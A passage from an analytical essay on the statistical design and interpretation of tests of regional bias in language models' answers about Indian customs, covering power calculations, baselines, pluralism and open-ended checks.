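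An average design effect can be misleading if design effects differ widely between regions. Skinner's *Analysis of Categorical Data for Complex Surveys* (2018) describes a second-order Rao–Scott correction that also adjusts the degrees of freedom for these differences. Skinner also warns against the Wald test, which uses all the estimated variances and covariances. In Thomas and Rao's 1987 simulations, the Wald test's false positive rate was often far above its stated level, while the rates for both Rao–Scott versions were much closer to theirs.

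Resampling whole questions gives a margin of error for each selection ratio. A computer draws 79 questions at random from the original 79, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 30 runs of each question together and recalculates both the observed and the expected counts. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of Central India's ratios form its confidence interval. Drawing individual runs instead would repeat the mistake of treating answers to the same question as independent.

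Even whole questions may not be independent. Indica's questions come from 39 topics, and a model that tends to mention Diwali may give related answers to several questions about festivals. Resampling whole topics would account for this but would probably widen the intervals.

A third approach, shuffling the region labels, tests the hypothesis of no tilt quite directly. The model's answers stay the same, but for each question a computer randomly reassigns the practices to regions. "Jewelry" might now belong to the South and "bangles" to Central India. The same reassignment must apply to all 30 runs of the question, so that the answers remain as consistent as before and only the regions they count toward change. The computer recalculates the chi-square statistic after each of several thousand shuffles, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the real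 one.

If models tend to choose widely shared practices and Central India has more of them, shuffling all five region labels could produce a significant result for that reason alone. A stricter test would swap labels only between options that belong to the same number of regions. In the gift question, it could swap the labels for jewelry, bangles and sweets, but "clothes" would stay assigned to the East and West.

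The most informative method is a multinomial model with question effects. It gives every option a score made up of two parts:

score = pull of the option's region + the option's own appeal

The probability of choosing an option is then e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the options in the question. The pull of a region is the same in every question. The appeal belongs to one option in one question, and the researcher assumes that these appeals follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. (The effect has to vary between the options. A single effect for the whole question would raise all the scores equally and cancel out.)

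This model separates the two null hypotheses. The absence of a tilt means that the regional pulls are equal, while random choice also requires that no option has any appeal of its own. A researcher could add the length of each option, or whether its wording is broad, to see how much of the apparent pull of Central India remains. However, the answer depends on the assumed distribution, which is hard to check with only 79 questions.

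The Python library *evalci* (2026) already supports some of these analyses. It provides clustered standard errors and resampling for tests of language models, and it handles repeated answers to the same item.

These corrections can change whether a result is significant. On nine pairs of translated prompts, Żatuchin found that chatbots named an individual in 36.7 per cent of answers to the English versions and 15.6 per cent of answers to the local-language versions. Treating the 180 answers in each group as independent would give a p-value of about 0.000005, but with a correction for repeated prompts it was 0.074. The difference may well be real, but nine pairs of prompts are too few to establish it.

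### How many questions are enough

The power of a test is its chance of finding an effect that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80 per cent. For a chi-square test with four degrees of freedom and a 5 per cent threshold, the number of independent answers this requires is

N = 11.94 / w²

A tilt of w = 0.3, about the size of Qwen's, needs 133 independent answers. DeepSeek's w of 0.19 needs about 347. (This uses its unrounded value of 0.1855, and a w of exactly 0.19 would need 331.) If a model always repeats itself, each question supplies only one independent answer, so these are also the numbers of questions required. A less consistent model needs fewer:

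| ρ | Independent answers that 30 runs are worth | Questions needed for w = 0.3 | Questions needed for w = 0.1855 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 37 | 96 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 69 | 180 |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 107 | 280 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 133 | 347 |

If a model always gives the same answer to a given question, a test with 79 questions has 80 per cent power only when w is about 0.39 or more, and none of the eight models has a w that large. A non-significant result after correction would therefore be weak evidence that a model selects regions uniformly.

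The published values of w are probably too high as estimates of the underlying tilt, because they include chance variation between questions. The imaginary model that always repeats itself has no tilt, but its w would typically be about 0.2. If the real tilts are smaller than the published ones, researchers would need more questions than the table suggests.

Extra runs are a poor substitute for independent answers, because however many times a researcher repeats a question, the answers are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten runs are worth 1.8 independent answers, thirty are worth 1.9, and a million would be worth 2. Miller suggests avoiding repetition when a model's developer makes the probabilities of its next word or letter available. For Indica, a researcher could read off the probability of each option letter and average it over the different orders of the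 options. This would remove the randomness of the runs but not the randomness from the choice of questions.

Variations on existing questions may not help much either. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within rules averaged 0.896, and allowing for it widened a typical margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Rewording the gift question 45 times might add almost as little information.

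New questions take a lot of work, because people in every region have to answer them. Only 15 per cent of Indica's 515 questions qualified for the test. At that rate, getting 133 qualifying questions would require about 870 questions in total, and getting 347 would require about 2,260. Including questions on which the regions gave just two different answers, such as the one about auspicious fabrics, would enlarge the set with much less work.

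A more focused hypothesis also reduces the number of answers needed. A researcher who predicts in advance that models favour Central and North India together can compare the pair with the other three regions, using a test with one degree of freedom that needs only about 88 independent answers for w = 0.3. In Indica's data, Qwen's excess for the two regions combined is about 2.6 standard errors even if ρ is 1, which would be significant for a planned comparison. But Madhusudan and colleagues don't report planning one, and a pair chosen because it came first in the results needs the stricter threshold of 3.08. A second study with new questions could test the same pair using the ordinary threshold of 1.96.

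### Eight models that agree

All eight models rank Central India first and the North second. If the models were unrelated and favored no region, the chance of them all ranking the same two regions first and second would be less than one in a billion. So it may seem pedantic to worry about the significance of each result separately.

However, the models answered the same questions and probably share much of their training text. If they also all tend to choose typical answers, and those answers happen to belong to Central India slightly more often in this set, a ninth model would favour Central India too. The models' agreement rules out separate, unrelated biases in each model, but it doesn't show that their shared preferences would favour the same region on other questions.

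Studies of other tasks suggest that a group of models is equivalent to far fewer independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used the design effect to measure how often nine models from seven families made the same mistakes when judging how two sentences relate, and found that they were equivalent to about two independent judges. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. These figures may not hold for questions about customs.

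Two independent models provide better evidence than one. The average counts of Indica's eight models give a chi-square statistic of about 140. If every model always repeated itself and the eight together provided only as much evidence as two independent models, the statistic should be divided by 15, giving 9.4, almost exactly at the significance threshold. With a ρ of 0.8 rather than 1, the result would be about 11.6, and allowing for shared credit would raise both figures. A real tilt toward Central and North India is therefore more likely than the single-model results suggest, unless the eight models agree with one another even more closely than the judges did.

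Agreement across questions would be stronger evidence than agreement across models. The individual answers would show whether Central and North India lead on most of the 79 questions or lead overall because of a few questions that every model answers the same way in all 30 runs. They would also show whether the two regions lead on the 18 questions about festivals and rituals as well as on the 61 about other areas of life.

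## Whether equal selection is the right standard

If a corrected test still found that models pick Central and North Indian practices more often than equal-chance selection would, it would show only that the observed counts differ from the expected ones. Calling that difference bias assumes that the model ought to have chosen the regions equally often, which no statistical test can establish. Madhusudan and colleagues take this for granted when they describe about 20 per cent per region as the result of "unbiased selection".

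In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six models each invent an American chief executive 30 times. Between 77 and 100 per cent of each model's characters were women. Women make up 33.0 per cent of actual American chief executives and 49.8 per cent of American residents, and equal selection of women and men would give 50 per cent. The results don't determine which of these figures to use as the benchmark. Every model exceeds all three, so the choice changes only the size of the excess here. When results are less lopsided, the choice can determine whether a group appears over-represented or under-represented.

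### A country split 80/20

A hypothetical country has two regions, the Plains with 80 per cent of the population and the Coast with 20 per cent. Their customs differ on 100 questions, and everyone within a region follows the same custom. A model answers each question once, giving the Plains custom 70 times and the Coast custom 30 times.

| Standard | Expected answers: Plains, Coast | Selection ratios: Plains, Coast | Chi-square | Verdict |
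|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection | 50, 50 | 1.40, 0.60 | 16.0 | Biased toward the Plains |
| Proportional to population | 80, 20 | 0.88, 1.50 | 6.25 | Biased toward the Coast |
| Most common practice | 100, 0 | – | – | Wrong on 30 questions |
| Name both regions, or ask | 0, 0 | – | – | Wrong on all 100 |

With two regions the 5 per cent threshold is 3.84, so the model is significantly biased in opposite directions under the first two standards. The other two have no chi-square value, because the formula would divide by an expected count of zero. Under those standards one marks each answer right or wrong instead of comparing shares. (The last verdict is fair only if the model was free to name both regions.)

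### What can be said for each standard

If answers followed population, practices from a region with 2 per cent of the people would come up only once or twice in 79 questions. Equal selection would make small regions appear more often. It treats each region's customs as an equally good answer to a question about the country, much as the US Senate gives every state two seats. It also needs no population figures.

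The cost is that people count unequally. In the example, each resident of the Coast has four times the weight of a resident of the Plains. As Zheng and colleagues point out, equal weight for categories also depends on how someone drew the categories. Divide the Plains into two provinces with identical customs, and equal selection among three regions would give the Plains practice about 67 answers out of 100. The model's 70 would then be unremarkable, with a chi-square of 0.5. (A lottery over options would still give 50, because the two provinces share an option.)

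Selection in proportion to population avoids this problem, because the Plains have 80 per cent of the people however many provinces they contain. It gives every person the same weight, and someone who read many of the model's answers would get an accurate picture of how people in the country live. Zheng and colleagues use this standard in their test. They argue that a prompt naming a place concerns everyone who lives there, but accept that a different purpose could justify a different standard.

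It's less clear that proportional selection helps someone who asks only once. One reader in five would be told the Coast's custom as if it were the whole country's, and would have no way of knowing that it wasn't.

For that reader, the most common practice is the safest short answer because it's right for more people than any other. It is also the literal answer to a question about the "most common" gift. Under this standard, a model that favoured Central India could be accurate if Central Indian practices were the most widespread. Even the gift question is hard to mark this way. Clothes are the gift in two of the five regions, and so is jewelry if the Central Indian answer of jewelry and sweets counts, so the two would tie if the regions had equal populations. The actual populations would have to decide between them. The standard also has a severe drawback for small regions, because the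 Coast's customs would never appear in an answer, no matter how many questions anyone asked.

The only policy that misleads nobody is to decline to choose, by listing the regional customs or asking which region the user means. But a list takes longer to read, and the model still has to select what goes on it. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made them list more answers per question. This tended to make them treat countries that share a language more equally, but the extra answers were often American. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.

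### Three kinds of pluralism

Research on pluralism in AI covers much the same choice. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three ways in which a model could reflect the variety of people's views:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
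- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone specifies it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

For the gift question, a list of all the regional gifts would be Overton-pluralistic. Asking which region the user means relies on steerable pluralism, because asking helps only if the model can then answer well for that region. Proportional selection is distributional pluralism with the country's residents as the population. Equal selection would fit that definition only if every region had the same number of people. Always giving the most common practice isn't pluralistic in any of these senses.

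Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose a population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask which population is right for a general system such as ChatGPT. For questions about India, it could be India's residents or the people who ask the model those questions.

The definition also applies to each question separately, so it is more demanding than a test of totals. A model that always gave the Plains practice on 80 questions and the Coast practice on the other 20 would match the population overall but fail on every question. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a similar problem with groups of people. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large second group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50/50 split. Indica's chi-square test adds up credit over 79 questions,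 so even a result of exactly 20 per cent for each region wouldn't establish distributional pluralism.

A forced choice can't detect Overton pluralism, because only a longer answer can include several practices. This matters because training seems to push models toward that kind of answer. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, trained models tend to combine in one long response the information that the original model would have spread over several. Their coverage of viewpoints is still far from complete. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight models covered the viewpoints of 1,208 people in a representative American sample, and the average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.

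Wu and Bodhwani add that coverage isn't enough, since a model could raise its score by listing as many gifts as possible. They pair coverage with validity, the share of the listed answers that people support. The reply "jewelry, bangles or a silver spoon" would have a coverage of 1/2, because it includes two of Indica's four options, and a validity of 2/3, because two of its three suggestions are valid. None of the 29 studies that met their criteria for classification tested Overton pluralism with countries or regions as the groups, so researchers who prefer this standard would have to build most of the test themselves.

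### Can models choose at random?

When applied to a single question, both equal and proportional selection require a model to vary its answer in the right proportions. Current models are very bad at this, even when the prompt states the proportions.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability was 49 per cent, the models answered "0" nearly every time. All eight models switched abruptly from "0" to "1" at 50 per cent, and raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum made almost no difference. In a more realistic task, five models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to one of two genes after seeing 1,000 fragments from gene A and 1,500 from gene B. All five correctly calculated that they should answer "A" 40 per cent of the time, but they almost never gave that answer.

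Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same gap in GPT-4o. The model gave 70/30 when they asked it to describe the distribution, but it gave the first option in all 200 calls when they asked for that split one answer at a time.

The failure is widespread. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate requests each, and 10 of the models failed on all 15. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that moving "left" and "right" to a different place in a list changed how often models picked them, although the prompt asked for equal probabilities. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* still described the problem as general in November 2026, though it relied on earlier experiments. However,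 the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B came within two percentage points of a 70/30 target in one of Jang and colleagues' tests. Models can also solve the problem by writing and running a program that draws random numbers, when they identify that the task requires one.

Madhusudan and colleagues never asked their models to choose at random, so the models didn't fail at an assigned task. But an inability to randomise doesn't excuse a regional imbalance, since even a model that always repeats the same choices can have those choices spread evenly among the regions.

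### How a slight preference becomes a near-total one

At a temperature of 1.0, selection counts reflect the probabilities that a model gives the options, but those probabilities can be far more extreme than the preferences the model learned from.

One cause lies in a common form of training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that this second model scores highly. A penalty, β, limits how far the language model can drift from its original behaviour. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where this process leads if it runs to its optimum. If a share p of people prefer the first of two answers, and the original model found both equally likely, the odds of the first answer become

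(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Typical values of β are between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power.

| People who prefer the first answer | How often the model gives it, β = 0.1 | How often the model gives it, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Any leaning in the original model multiplies these odds. In the extreme case, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls "preference collapse", the model drops the minority's answer altogether. The paper reports this in experiments with two small models.

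Real training may stop short of the optimum, and this can't be the only cause. Jang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, whose developer describes no training of this kind, also became worse at matching target distributions after it learned to follow instructions. In OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of its training, the share of answers that would have had to change to match the target rose at each stage, from 24 per cent in the original model to 32, 41 and finally 44 per cent. The damage is at least partly reversible. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained three models on tasks with naturally varied answers, and the resulting models often matched target distributions better than the original models had.

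In the country with two regions, suppose a model leans toward the Plains practice on 70 questions and toward the Coast practice on 30, but only by 51 to 49 each time. If it answered in those proportions, the Plains would get about 50 of the 100 answers. If it always gave its most likely answer, the Plains would get 70, just as they would if the model leaned by 99 to 1 on the same questions. The selection share shows how many questions a region came out ahead on, but not by how much.

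Central India's average excess of 37 per cent in Indica could come from tiny or very strong underlying preferences, so it doesn't mean that the models find Central Indian practices 37 per cent more typical.

To see how close a choice was, a researcher could ask the model to estimate what percentage of Indians would give each gift. Jang and colleagues tested this kind of estimate on 100 American survey questions. Compared with the real results, a single estimate misplaced 22 per cent of the answers on average, while the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents misplaced 46 per cent. An error of 22 per cent is still large, but an estimate of 40 per cent for jewelry and 35 per cent for clothes would at least show a close call that a forced choice can hide.

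### What a study should state in advance

Researchers should choose the baseline before they see the results. Otherwise, they could report a bias toward the Plains or toward the Coast from the same 70/30 answers by changing the expected counts.

Researchers should also explain why the baseline fits the purpose of the test. Equal selection makes sense for a study of whether small regions disappear from a model's answers. Population would be a better basis for a study of whether the answers reflect how most people live. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) apply this idea to image generators. They let the user declare a target mix of people and measure how closely the images match it, without claiming that the target is the correct one. The questions must also fit the baseline, so a study that expects equal selection shouldn't ask for the "most common" gift or the "most appropriate"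 answer.

Finally, researchers should report the results under at least one other baseline. When Zheng and colleagues replaced population shares with equal categories and left the models' outputs unchanged, the scores for individual comparisons changed by an average of 0.28 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. For Indica, a second baseline would need new expected counts but no new answers from the models. If Central and North India were also over-selected relative to their populations, the claim of bias would be much stronger. If the excess appeared only under the equal-selection baseline, the results would still show that models don't select every region equally, but not that they misrepresent how most Indians live.

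## Checking the result with region-named and open-ended questions

Comparing a forced-choice result with a second baseline requires no new answers from the model, but two other checks do. The first uses questions that name a region and ask for a short answer, which helps to show whether the model rarely selects that region because it lacks information about the customs there. The second uses questions that still name no region but have no answer options, which shows whether the model defaults to the same regions when its answers are unrestricted.

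### Naming the region

For the first check, Madhusudan and colleagues turned every entry in the regional answer key into a region-named question, 1,630 in all. The prompt asked for one sentence, as brief as possible, and each of the eight models answered every question 30 times.

That comes to more than 390,000 answers, too many to mark by hand, so Gemini 3 Flash compared each one with the residents' answer. A fully correct answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point.

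| Model | Incorrect | Partly correct | Fully correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 17.8% | 61.3% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 14.5% | 65.8% | 19.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 67.6% | 18.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.6% | 64.2% | 18.2% | 50.3% |
| Mistral Large | 15.4% | 68.4% | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 69.3% | 14.9% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6% | 75.3% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
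| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3% | 75.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |

Two people independently marked 200 of the answers. They agreed with each other 97 per cent of the time and with Gemini 87 to 88 per cent of the time. Gemini also marked its own answers, but there is no sign that it favoured them, since it gave itself the lowest share of full marks. The disagreements are a greater concern because only 13 to 21 per cent of answers got full marks. If 12 or 13 per cent of all marks are wrong, the true share could be several points higher or lower.

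Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the models lack region-specific knowledge, but the marking rule makes this lack look worse than it is. Gemini had instructions to mark an answer as only partly correct if it went beyond the residents' answer, even if the addition was true. Asked what ornaments men in Central India wear every day, Qwen listed a chain, a wristwatch and sometimes a ring or a thread. The answer key lists only rings, so Qwen got half a point. But the key includes only what at least four of the five residents said, so Qwen would have lost half a point for listing a chain even if three of them had mentioned chains too.

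The researchers found that 89 of 100 partly correct answers from Claude had the right core but added too much. If that holds for all of Claude's partly correct answers, about 81 per cent of its answers contained what the residents said, although only 14 per cent got full marks. The 81 per cent is probably too high, because some of these answers match the residents' answers only loosely. In one example, residents of West India said that talking to other students during a lesson was disrespectful, while Llama's answer was interrupting, making eye contact, or crossing one's arms and legs.

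### Equally vague about every region

For any one model, the share of fully correct answers differed by three to five percentage points between regions, with North and Central India slightly ahead. Average scores were between 49 and 54 per cent in every region. The lead may be due to chance, because each region has only about 330 questions. If a model always gets the same mark on a given question, the choice of questions alone could produce a gap of nearly six points between two regions.

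Models that favour two regions by default seem about equally vague about all five. This makes it less likely that they underrepresent the West because they lack information about it.

The scores are only a rough check, though, because they cover all 1,630 questions, of which at most 395 come from the 79 questions in the forced choice. On many of the others, the regions share a custom, so a model can answer correctly about the West without knowing anything specific to it.

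A model could ignore the region's name without showing a large gap in scores between regions. Suppose it always answers with Central India's practice and gets full marks on 20 per cent of the questions that name Central India. Other regions share Central India's practice roughly 60 to 68 per cent of the time, so it would get full marks on about 12 to 14 per cent of their questions. The gap would be six to eight points, not much more than the gap actually measured. Marking each answer against the other regions' entries as well would reveal this, because the model's answers about the West would match Central India's entries better than the West's own.

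Producing an answer is also harder than recognising one. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), which tests knowledge of a people in south-eastern Nigeria, GPT-4o mini chose the right option on 87.0 per cent of multiple-choice questions but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3 per cent of its open answers. Indica's forced choice requires only recognition. A model could recognise one region's customs much better than another's and still write equally vague sentences about both.

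### The same options with a place named

A closer comparison keeps the same answer options and adds only the name of the place to the question. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 304 questions about food, family and leisure in 12 cultures. Each question had four unlabelled options, each from a different culture.

When the prompt named no place, the six models gave about 35 per cent of their choices to British and American options, after an adjustment for how often each culture appeared, compared with 17 per cent under equal selection. When the prompt stated the user's location, the models picked that culture's option 43 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Adding that the user wanted a locally appropriate choice raised this to between 50 and 66 per cent.

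In Arora and colleagues' test, stating the location helped least for Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam, the three cultures that the models also chose least by default. This suggests that missing knowledge contributes to the default. It may matter less in Indica, because models' knowledge probably differs less between two Indian regions than between Britain and Ethiopia. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation even in Arora and colleagues' test, because the default hardly changed when the prompt included a one-line cultural fact about every option.

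Running the same test on Indica would take little compute. Naming each region in turn before the 79 multiple-choice questions would require at most 11,850 one-letter answers per model. If a model then reliably picked the Western option for West India, it has evidently learned the custom but does not default to it when asked about India as a whole.

### LocQA

The second check is to ask region-agnostic questions without answer options. Madhusudan and colleagues didn't try this, but LocQA, by Mor-Lan and colleagues, applies it to countries.

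This set of 44 questions in 12 languages showed how often models assume a question is about the United States. The questions cover topics such as the start of the fiscal year and the shape of a stop sign, and 16 bilingual annotators supplied the answers for 49 locales. (A locale is a country paired with a language, so the United States counts once for English and once for Spanish.) Each of the 32 models received only the question, with no instructions, and answered it once in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified which of the annotators' answers each reply gave as correct. Its judgements matched those of people in 92 per cent of a sample of 80, and using GPT-5-mini instead produced very similar results.

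Most of these questions concern laws and institutions, so LocQA is an imperfect guide to how models treat customs. It is useful here mainly for showing how to count answers to open-ended questions.

Mor-Lan and colleagues measure the American default by subtracting the expected share of American answers (26 per cent) from the observed share (50 per cent). The difference averaged 24 points and ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

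Open replies also show how American answers appear. On average, 17.5 per cent of replies gave a correct local answer and needlessly added the American one, while 6.5 per cent gave the American answer instead of the local one. In another 8.7 per cent, the language had several valid answers and the model preferred the one that matched the United States. A forced-choice question can't separate these cases, even though a reader who gets both answers is much better off than one who gets only the American answer.

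Some replies avoid the question. Among instruction-tuned models, 18.2 per cent of replies contained none of the known answers, and the share ranged from 5 to 51 per cent across models. A model that often gives such replies will have a low American score for that reason alone. When the researchers left these replies out, the models' ranking was similar (a rank correlation of 0.81).

### Answers that several countries share

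For countries that share a language, LocQA uses a selection ratio much like Indica's:

ratio = country's share of all matches in the replies / its expected share

An answer that *m* countries share counts in full for each of them, so the expected counts include it *m* times for each country. This uniform-over-regions baseline suits open replies because it doesn't require a list of options.

Suppose Spanish had only three locales: Mexico and the United States, where the emergency number is 911, and Spain, where it is 112. The expected counts are 2, 2 and 1, or 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The ratios then depend on the model's replies as follows:

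| How the model replies | Mexico | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "911" | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Picks a country at random and gives its number | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always gives both numbers | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

The last row shows a flaw in the measure. A reply that gives both numbers is the most helpful, but it makes Spain look heavily over-represented because the expected shares assume one answer per reply. The models tested in LocQA often gave several answers, so some of the apparent bias may come from complete replies to questions where a country's answer is unusual.

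### Larger populations and instruction tuning

In Spanish, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

A country's ratio tended to rise with the number of people there who speak the language. The correlation with the logarithm of that number was 0.64. The logarithm accounted for 41 per cent of the variation between countries and the plain number for only 14 per cent, so the ratio followed the order of magnitude of the number of speakers more closely than the number itself. On average, a country with ten times as many speakers had a ratio only 0.19 higher. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines", a strong description given that 59 per cent of the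 variation remains unexplained.

Wealth was not tested. Spain and France are both rich and populous, so their high ratios can't show whether wealth or population matters. Comparing countries also can't show whether population predicts the default region within one country.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions further tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt began with three neutral examples, such as 2 + 2, so that the base models would reply in the right form. In every model family, the tuned versions gave more American answers than the base models.

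The more answers per question a model gained through tuning, the more its American score rose (r = 0.95). The link between longer lists and more equal treatment of countries that share a language was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.47, p = 0.146). Part of the first correlation follows from how the score is defined. A reply counts as American if it includes the American answer, so a model that listed every country's answer would get the highest possible American score.

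LocQA also includes a version of the first check, with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico" before the question. Among models that got more than 70 per cent of these right, the more accurate ones had a larger share of American answers among their mistakes (r = 0.64). This suggests that a default can persist after the prompt has named a place. It doesn't mean that the more accurate models gave more American answers, because they made fewer mistakes. For Indica, one could check whether wrong answers about West India tend to describe Central Indian customs.

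### Closed and open versions of the same question

Mor-Lan and colleagues chose open questions partly because of an earlier comparison of formats. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) had five models answer survey questions about values while playing a 52-year-old married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. The two closed formats used the survey's answer scale and the same scale reversed. In the two open formats, the model gave its opinion of a statement after being told either to take a clear stance or to express itself freely. GPT-4o converted the open replies to the survey's scale, and the researchers compared all four sets with real survey results. They measured how well the models matched a named country's values, so their results are not direct evidence about default regions.

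One part of the study used ten questions from the World Values Survey. With English prompts and partial credit for near misses, an open format came closest to the real answers in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country: all five models for the United States, three for Germany and two for Bangladesh. If open and closed formats were equally good and the 15 results were independent, open formats would come closest in 10 or more combinations about 15 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that open questions give a better match.

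There is evidence that question format can matter a great deal for a particular model. With an open question and an instruction to take a clear stance, Llama 3.3's score for the United States rose from 47 to 78 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1's score for Germany fell from 89 to 62 per cent. Some of this may be due to wording, since people might also answer the two versions differently. The closed version asked how justifiable abortion is, and the open version asked for an opinion on the statement that it is always justifiable.

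The open formats also allow replies that take no position. Between 5 and 7 per cent of the open replies for Germany and the United States fitted no point on the scale, while every closed reply fitted one. Kabir and colleagues regard such replies as useful information that closed questions do not capture.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, changed less between formats. They described 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as a guest handing the host a wrapped present at a birthday party in Indonesia. Three models either chose between two actions or gave advice in their own words. With the country named, they chose the locally documented action 76 to 87 per cent of the time but recommended it in only 58 to 75 per cent of open answers. (Guessing would give 50 per cent in the choice.)

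When the questions named no country, the models' open-ended advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points better than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced that gap to 7 to 9 points. It also improved open-ended answers by 15 to 23 points overall, but multiple-choice answers by only 6 to 11. The models' defaults seem to have had more influence when the questions listed no options. A list of options may lead a model to select a practice that it would not otherwise have mentioned.

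### If the formats agree or disagree

To run the second check on Indica, a researcher could ask the 79 questions without options, match each reply to the answer key, and calculate the expected counts as if regions were picked uniformly at random. If the replies still matched Central and North India more often than expected, the wording of the options would no longer be a good explanation, and people who ask ordinary questions about India would probably get similarly skewed answers. Agreement between the two formats wouldn't show whether the models favour regions or just typical answers, because a model that favours typical answers could name jewelry as a gift in either format. Both formats would also depend on answers from the same five people in each region.

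If the results disagreed because the models usually listed gifts from several regions or asked where the parents live, Indica's result would describe a preference that users rarely see. The overlong answers to region-named questions make this fairly plausible, and some models decline to answer even when given options. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of questions about cities when the prompt gave no cultural context.

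If a different region led in the open replies, the wording of the options would be the first thing to examine. If many replies matched no region's entry in the key, the key might be too narrow or the replies too general. If Central India's lead grew, the forced choice would have understated the default, and Arif and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen.

Tests of different things can also find different defaults. *IndicFairFace* (2026) reports that several families of image models took 45 to 50 per cent of their top 500 "Indian" faces from five states and territories. The five included Tamil Nadu and Puducherry, which are in Indica's South, a region whose customs the text models tended to under-select.

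The two checks together would also show whether a user can get around a default by naming the region. If a model leaves West India's customs out of its open answers about India but describes them well when asked about West India, naming the region is enough to get them. It won't help much if the model can't describe those customs. However, stories in *Localized Cultural Knowledge* became more alike and more stereotyped when the prompt stated the country.

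## Population density and economic status as predictors of the dominant region

If models do treat one region as the default, it would help to predict which one in countries nobody has tested. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that because Eastern China has a higher population density and economic status, models might favour Eastern practices, "parallel to our finding of Central/North India bias."

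They don't test this guess, and "parallel" could mean either that China would also have a default region or that regions become defaults because they are dense and rich, in India as in China. Their explanation of the Indian result relies on language and media, which fits the first, weaker meaning better. The stronger meaning is more interesting because it would make default regions predictable from statistics on density and wealth. It can also be checked against the Indian results, since it implies that Central and North India should be denser or richer than the rest of the country.

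### Where Uttar Pradesh belongs

Checking this requires knowing which states make up each region. The paper lists them only for the South: Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Telangana and three small territories. For the rest, it refers to two medical reviews. One of these, *Mapping the burden prevalence of neural tube defects across Indian regions* (Sinha, Mudgal and colleagues, 2025), combines 33 studies of birth defects and describes Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh as northern and Odisha as eastern.

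The placement of Uttar Pradesh matters most because it has about 200 million people. If it belongs to the North, Central India consists mainly of Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh. But India's National Family Health Survey classifies Uttar Pradesh as Central, and Indica may do the same, so the table gives both versions.

| Region | Average selection ratio | Population (millions) | People per km² | Income per head |
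|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, without Uttar Pradesh | 1.37 | 98 | 220 | ₹140,000 |
| Central, with Uttar Pradesh | 1.37 | 298 | 440 | ₹110,000 |
| North, with Uttar Pradesh | 1.21 | 369 | 410 | ₹160,000 |
| North, without Uttar Pradesh | 1.21 | 169 | 260 | ₹230,000 |
| South | 0.88 | 253 | 390 | ₹310,000 |
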